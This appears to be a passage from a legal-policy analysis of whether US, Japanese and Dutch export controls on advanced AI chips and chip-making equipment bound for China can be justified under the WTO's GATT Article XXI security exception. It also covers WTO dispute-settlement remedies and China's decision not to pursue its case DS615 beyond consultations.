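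China's policy of "military-civil fusion" raises the likelihood further. Svetlicinii and Su describe official 2017 plans to share laboratories between civilian and military researchers and to encourage private companies to supply the People's Liberation Army directly. But a national policy is weak evidence about any one customer. A presumption of denial also fits badly with Svetlicinii and Su's second stage, since BIS can refuse a licence without any evidence about the shipment.

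An army can rent computing time from a cloud company while the chip stays in a civilian building, which the 1947 drafters could not have foreseen. The iron ore, by contrast, would have reached the army as steel. The word "indirectly" probably covers rented computing, but no tribunal has considered the question.

**The same chip, with evidence of military purchases**, is the best realistic case for the United States. If the evidence concerns the buyer, refusing the export fits the ground closely. In October 2023, for example, the United States put 42 Chinese companies on the Entity List, accusing them of supplying American-origin chips to Russia's defence sector. Svetlicinii and Su accept that the ground would justify the listings if the accusation was true. The ground covers supply to Russia's military because the text refers to "a military establishment" without saying whose.

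General evidence is weaker. Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters report that China's military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban, and infers that bans on commercial chips probably satisfy the second half. The report shows that the Chinese military wants these chips, but not that an order from a video or shopping company would supply the military.

Ikeda gives the analogy of a state that bans exports of a common turtle because customs officers cannot distinguish it from an endangered one. Such a ban is reasonable up to a point, but if traders export 100,000 common turtles for every endangered one, the state's aim becomes doubtful. Officers also cannot tell which of two identical chips will end up in a military laboratory, so some overreach is defensible. How much is defensible depends on the proportion of chips that reach military users, which a few confirmed purchases do not establish.

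In practice the United States may not have to prove much. Article XXI(a) lets it withhold intelligence, and Svetlicinii and Su expect panels to relax the standard of proof in response. They fear it will then be enough to show that a chip *could* have a military use. *Dual-Use Items and the WTO*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, proposes explicit standards of proof for this ground to reduce the risk of abuse. If a panel adopted none, the second half of the ground would have few limits, because nearly every advanced product has some military use.

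### Military modernisation or technological leadership

The plausibility test applies to this ground too, because it comes from the opening words that all three grounds share. One defendant has failed it, in *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020). Qatar complained under the intellectual property agreement about Saudi conduct after the two countries broke off relations. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia had a security interest in protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. It excused measures that kept Qataris from enforcing their rights in Saudi Arabia, but not the Saudi refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programmes on a large scale. The piracy also harmed companies from other countries, and tolerating it had no plausible connection with fighting terrorism.

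Jaffe expects the chip controls to pass, which seems right because denying a rival advanced chips has an obvious connection with slowing its military. China might point out that the foreign direct product rule also harms third countries, as the piracy did. But stopping a shipment from Taiwan also keeps chips from China's military.

The harder test is whether the controls are "primarily aimed at" military supply. A partly commercial motive did not weaken the defence in the Russian transit case, but it could here, because this ground depends on the measure's aim. US officials have described the controls' aim in different ways. In 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then a senior Commerce Department official, said that new controls would impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its ability to repress human rights. The first two aims fit the ground. Svetlicinii and Su conclude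 that the third does not, unless the military itself carries out the repression.

Remarks by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, support China's case better. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, he called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a "national security imperative". That goal resembles the "long term plans" that the drafters refused to exempt in 1947. Ikeda similarly concludes that a state cannot use the military supply ground to weaken a rival's economy merely because military strength ultimately depends on it. In April 2023, however, Sullivan described the controls as covering "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries "intent on challenging us militarily".

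The design of the controls is mixed evidence of a military purpose. Performance thresholds limit the strictest rules to powerful chips, and the November 2026 rule spares commercial recommender systems, which suggests that BIS is trying to separate military from commercial uses. But BIS already keeps a Military End User List for buyers it has linked to foreign militaries, and the chip rules go far beyond that list, covering companies because their headquarters are in China. A panel could reasonably find that military modernisation was the main aim of the 2022 rule and still doubt that every later restriction had the same aim.

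China has reason not to press for a very narrow reading of the exception, because it has justified its own export controls with essentially the same argument the United States makes about chips. When it restricted civilian drone exports in 2023, its commerce ministry cited the risk that buyers would convert high-performance models to military use.

### Chips for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed the decision about three months later. That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that export controls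 "aren't bargaining chips".

The price rose with the more powerful H200, which the administration agreed to allow in late 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang offered 15% and they settled on 25%, according to the transcript reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). The January 2026 chip tariff is one way to collect the money, since the H200s pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

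Few chips have shipped on these terms. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, but *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (BigGo Finance, 2026) describes sales as minimal because both Washington and Beijing control the shipments. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August 2026. The US had licensed each company to receive up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A week later, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

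Selling some chips does not by itself undercut the security plea. Governments license arms exports for profit, and the United States can say that the H200 is weak enough, or its customers well enough vetted, for the risk to be acceptable. The fee is harder to explain, because a chip is no less useful to an army after Nvidia has paid a quarter of the price to the US Treasury. The H20 is China's best example, because within a few months the US government banned the chip, allowed it again and took a share of the sales. If officials would drop a restriction for money, a panel may doubt that they considered it necessary for security.

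The 2025 deals should weaken the US defense only for the chips they allow to be sold. BIS still presumes it will deny export licenses for stronger chips, and the deals are weak evidence of what a different administration intended in October 2022.

The fee could also prompt its own complaint. Article I covers charges on exports too, so a charge that applies only to sales to China looks discriminatory. The United States would then have to defend the charge itself under Article XXI. The panel in the Saudi case examined each measure separately, and a revenue share seems to have little connection to military supply, just as the piracy in that case had little connection to terrorism.

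### Japan and the Netherlands

Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's advanced chip-making equipment, introduced export controls on it in 2023. Neither country's controls name China. This makes little difference under Article XI, which applies whatever the destination, but it helps the two countries more under Article I, where China would have to show unequal treatment in practice. China could still succeed, since the Appellate Body held in *Canada – Autos* (2000) that a rule can discriminate without naming a country. Evidence that officials approve German orders and refuse similar Chinese ones would help its case.

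Neutral wording has a modest advantage under the military supply ground as well. If officials examine each order for its likely end use, the system resembles the one the United States defended in 1949. Ikeda would also accept a lower likelihood of military use for a licence check than for a ban. But equipment is a step further from the military than chips are. A lithography machine goes to a factory that makes chips for a data centre, which may or may not serve the army. The Australian delegate who raised the issue of iron ore doubted in 1947 that even a factory producing some war materials would be a "military establishment".

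Article XXI protects only a member's own essential security interests. Both governments acted after pressure from Washington, but the text does not exclude measures that another country suggested, and panels leave members wide freedom to define their essential security interests. Japan has a straightforward case because it is China's neighbour, the two countries dispute islands in the East China Sea, and several of the missiles China fired in August 2022 landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone.

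The Netherlands has no comparable confrontation with China. It would probably have to argue that its security depends on the United States and NATO, so that a stronger Chinese military threatens it through its allies. A panel could accept that argument if the Dutch government explained the connection in its own terms, but a record showing that it acted only to satisfy Washington would weaken its case. The Dutch position is stronger than the American one on motive, because the Dutch controls are difficult to describe as protection for domestic industry. They restrict sales by ASML, the country's most important technology company, whose chief executive had publicly questioned the American rules.

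## What a WTO ruling could change

If the security exception does not cover the chip controls, the United States has probably been in breach of GATT since October 2022, with or without a ruling. But China has no remedy unless a panel rules in its favour and WTO members adopt the ruling, and the United States can block adoption.

### How a Chinese win would end

China would first ask the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), in which all WTO members sit, to set up a panel. The United States could block the first request. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that it did so on 24 November 2026, when Brazil asked for a panel on US tariffs. The United States could not block a second request, because the DSB then sets up the panel unless every member present opposes it, including the complainant. The DSB adopts panel reports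 by the same rule, so the losing side has no veto.

If the panel found that the controls breach Article XI and that Article XXI does not excuse them, the United States would get a reasonable period to comply once the DSB adopted the report. If it did not comply, China could seek permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on American goods, up to a value set by arbitrators. In 2019, arbitrators set that value at about $3.6 billion a year in a case China had brought over US anti-dumping duties.

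An appeal would keep a panel ruling against the United States from taking effect. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while it is under appeal, and the Appellate Body has no members to hear the case. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". *Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (Maruyama and Wolff, 2023) counts 15 such appeals up to January 2023. Without an adopted report, the United States would have no ruling to comply with, and China could not get WTO permission to retaliate.

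The United States appealed the December 2022 reports into the void. *WTO* (Kanth, 2024) quotes people familiar with the steel case who called the US appeal "frozen for eternity". The United States kept the tariffs and in 2025 doubled the steel rate to 50%. China had responded to the steel tariffs with its own in 2018. A panel ruled against those in August 2023, and a month later China also appealed into the void.

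Even an adopted ruling does not guarantee compliance. The United States lost a case about Japanese steel in 2001, and in April 2026 it was still promising to confer with Congress about the part of the ruling it had not carried out (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). Maruyama and Wolff expect governments to resist rulings on security even more stubbornly.

A ruling in China's favor would probably change other countries' policies more than US policy. Governments under American pressure to copy the controls could cite the panel's report as a reason to refuse, even if the WTO never adopted it.

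### The blocked appeal court

At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. The United States rejected the proposal, the 102nd of its kind, saying it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of the Appellate Body departing from the WTO agreements. In October, members had discussed making panel reports final, which would stop losing parties from blocking a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. However, changing the dispute rules requires American consent.

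When the United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, its complaints were mainly about rulings on anti-dumping duties and subsidies. Security rulings now make that block harder to lift, even though it deprives them of effect. Maruyama and Wolff argue that, after the first security ruling in 2019, the United States is unlikely to accept binding dispute settlement again unless members agree that panels cannot review security claims. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The conundrum of the essential security exception*, also identified this as a key sticking point in the talks.

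Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. China, Japan and the European Union belong to it, but the United States does not.

### Compensation instead of review

A non-violation complaint would avoid the dispute over whether panels can review the security exception, because it is based on a lost benefit rather than a breach. The benefit is normally market access expected from a tariff concession. A government that loses may keep the measure but must make an adjustment, which can include compensation. Governments have seldom brought such complaints.

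A working party on the draft trade charter wrote in January 1948 that security action in wartime could be "entirely consistent with the Charter" and still nullify other members' benefits. This gives some support to the American view that the drafters had non-violation complaints in mind as the remedy in security cases. Like the 1947 record, though, it leaves open who was to decide whether the security exception applied.

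Maruyama and Wolff, both former general counsels of USTR, propose a faster remedy that would not require a ruling on whether Article XXI applied. In one version of their proposal, the WTO's Director-General would immediately appoint a panel, which would have 60 days to reach a preliminary finding on whether the measure had harmed the complainant's trade. The panel would also assess the damage, and the two governments would then negotiate compensation. If they failed to agree, the complainant could suspend trade concessions of equal value.

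Their other version follows GATT Article XXVIII, under which a member that withdraws a tariff concession must agree on compensation or let others withdraw equivalent concessions. The injured member could retaliate after about 60 days without first going to a panel. A panel would examine the case only if the other side considered the retaliation excessive.

The best argument for this "rebalancing" is speed. A government with a sham security claim can now keep its restriction through three to five years of litigation. Under rebalancing, its trading partners could retaliate within months. But the scale of retaliation would depend on the trade affected, not the merits of the claim, so a government under military attack could face as much as one protecting its steelmakers. The right to retaliate is also of little use to a small economy, because its tariffs would do little harm to a large one.

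The Biden administration proposed something close to this in December 2024. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures*, a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, sets out the terms. The complainant would agree not to challenge the security claim. In return, the defendant would not contest the non-violation complaint, an arbitrator would value the lost benefits, and the complainant could suspend tariff concessions worth that amount. The defendant's promise would apply only if the complainant had not already taken countermeasures. According to the post, this arrangement would answer two earlier worries, that non-violation complaints are hard to win and that their usual remedy may be weak.

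Both US papers ask members to declare the exception self-judging, but only the first offers compensation in return. The second, from March 2026 (WT/GC/W/998), proposes an "authoritative interpretation" that would adopt the US reading in full, making both the listed grounds and necessity self-judging. A panel could only note that a member had invoked the exception. The paper's section on security does not mention compensation or non-violation complaints.

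A later post on the same blog, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, asks whether the 2024 terms are still on offer. The United States does not seem to have answered. If they are not, non-violation complaints would stay in GATT, but the United States would no longer be promising not to contest them. It might even argue that a panel must stop hearing such a complaint, because the proposed rule covers "any dispute" in which a member invokes the exception. The 2024 draft contained the same words, but it also included the compensation terms.

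### The votes for an interpretation

Article IX of the WTO's founding agreement allows members to adopt an interpretation by a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the 166 members. They appear never to have adopted one, and they normally decide by consensus. The same article forbids using interpretations to undermine the rules on amendments, and opponents could argue that the US text does this.

The March proposal looks unlikely to win a majority. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) reports that China and the African Group both object to the abuse of security exceptions and want the WTO to regulate their use strictly. The African Group has more than 40 members, so together with China it could defeat the proposal. Britain took a middle position and sought a solution that would satisfy all members. All three submitted their papers shortly before the March proposal, so they were not replying to it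 directly, but the United States had already called the exception self-judging in December 2025.

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, later in March, but there is no sign that they acted on the proposal. The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, met on 5 and 6 October and made no concrete decisions on reform, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported. That month's reform talks had four tracks: decision-making, foundational issues, development and the "level playing field". The WTO (2026) account of them does not mention the security exception. By late October, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the prospects of any reform agreement as poor.

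### What is a refused chip worth?

Compensation for the chip controls would be hard to calculate. If BIS refused a licence for 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the American seller would lose a $3 billion sale. If the United States instead shut out $3 billion of Chinese steel, Chinese exporters would lose the sales, and China could ask to restrict a similar value of American goods.

In the chip case, the American company loses $3 billion in sales, while the Chinese buyer keeps its money but goes without the chips. If the buyer can get the same computing power from Chinese chips for $4 billion, its extra cost is $1 billion. Chinese chipmakers gain part of that, so the loss to China as a whole may be smaller. If no substitute exists, the loss is whatever the buyer would have earned with the chips, which an arbitrator could only estimate. Depending on how the loss is calculated, the same refusal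 could justify retaliation worth a few hundred million dollars or several billion.

An ordinary non-violation complaint might fail before anyone did this calculation. US tariff concessions cover goods entering the United States, and export controls don't affect them. China would have to identify some other benefit, such as an expectation that it could buy American technology. The United States could answer that it already controlled strategic exports when China joined the WTO in 2001.

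Under the 2024 terms, China would not have to make that argument, because the defendant agrees not to contest the claim. Maruyama and Wolff's panel version could also cover the chip controls, since it counts harm to a member's imports as well as its exports, but their version without a panel is written for import restrictions. Either proposal would give China the right to raise tariffs on American goods, but this would not supply it with chips.

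### Why China has not asked for a panel

China does not appear to have explained why it has left DS615 at the consultation stage, so its motives must be inferred.

The lack of a remedy, though the obvious explanation, cannot be the only one. Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own WTO membership, obtained its panel against the United States in February 2021, more than a year after the Appellate Body stopped working. China also still litigates, and in July 2026 a panel issued its report on a Chinese complaint about Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles. China could even get a binding decision on Japanese or Dutch controls on chip-making equipment, because China, Japan and the European Union all belong to the MPIA, but it has apparently brought no such case.

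Retaliation outside the WTO has served China better. In July 2023 it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued new chip rules, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. That October it announced controls on some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, a close parallel to the foreign direct product rule.

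China officially justifies its own export controls on national security grounds. Maruyama and Wolff had already concluded in 2023 that China was retaliating against US technology controls without saying so. The timing of the December 2024 ban strongly supports this conclusion, although the April 2025 licensing followed new US tariffs and may have had more to do with those. The pressure from China's controls led the United States, in the truce of autumn 2025, to suspend the extension of its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, while China suspended its October rules for a year. China's WTO case, DS615, has produced no comparable concession.

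China's mineral and drone controls also depend on the security exception, so a ruling that narrows it could hurt China too. Gallium, for example, is used in military radar but also in phone chargers and LEDs. If a panel held that the exception's military supply ground does not cover goods with mainly civilian uses, the ruling would weaken the legal defense of both the American chip controls and the Chinese gallium ban. China already lost a case over rare-earth exports in 2014, when its defense relied mainly on conservation.

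An American win would protect China's mineral controls, but it would also end China's claim that the chip controls are illegal. A panel case would probably also draw attention to the Chinese military's purchases of American chips. While DS615 stays in consultations, China can keep calling the US controls unlawful without a panel testing that claim or supplying arguments against China's own controls.
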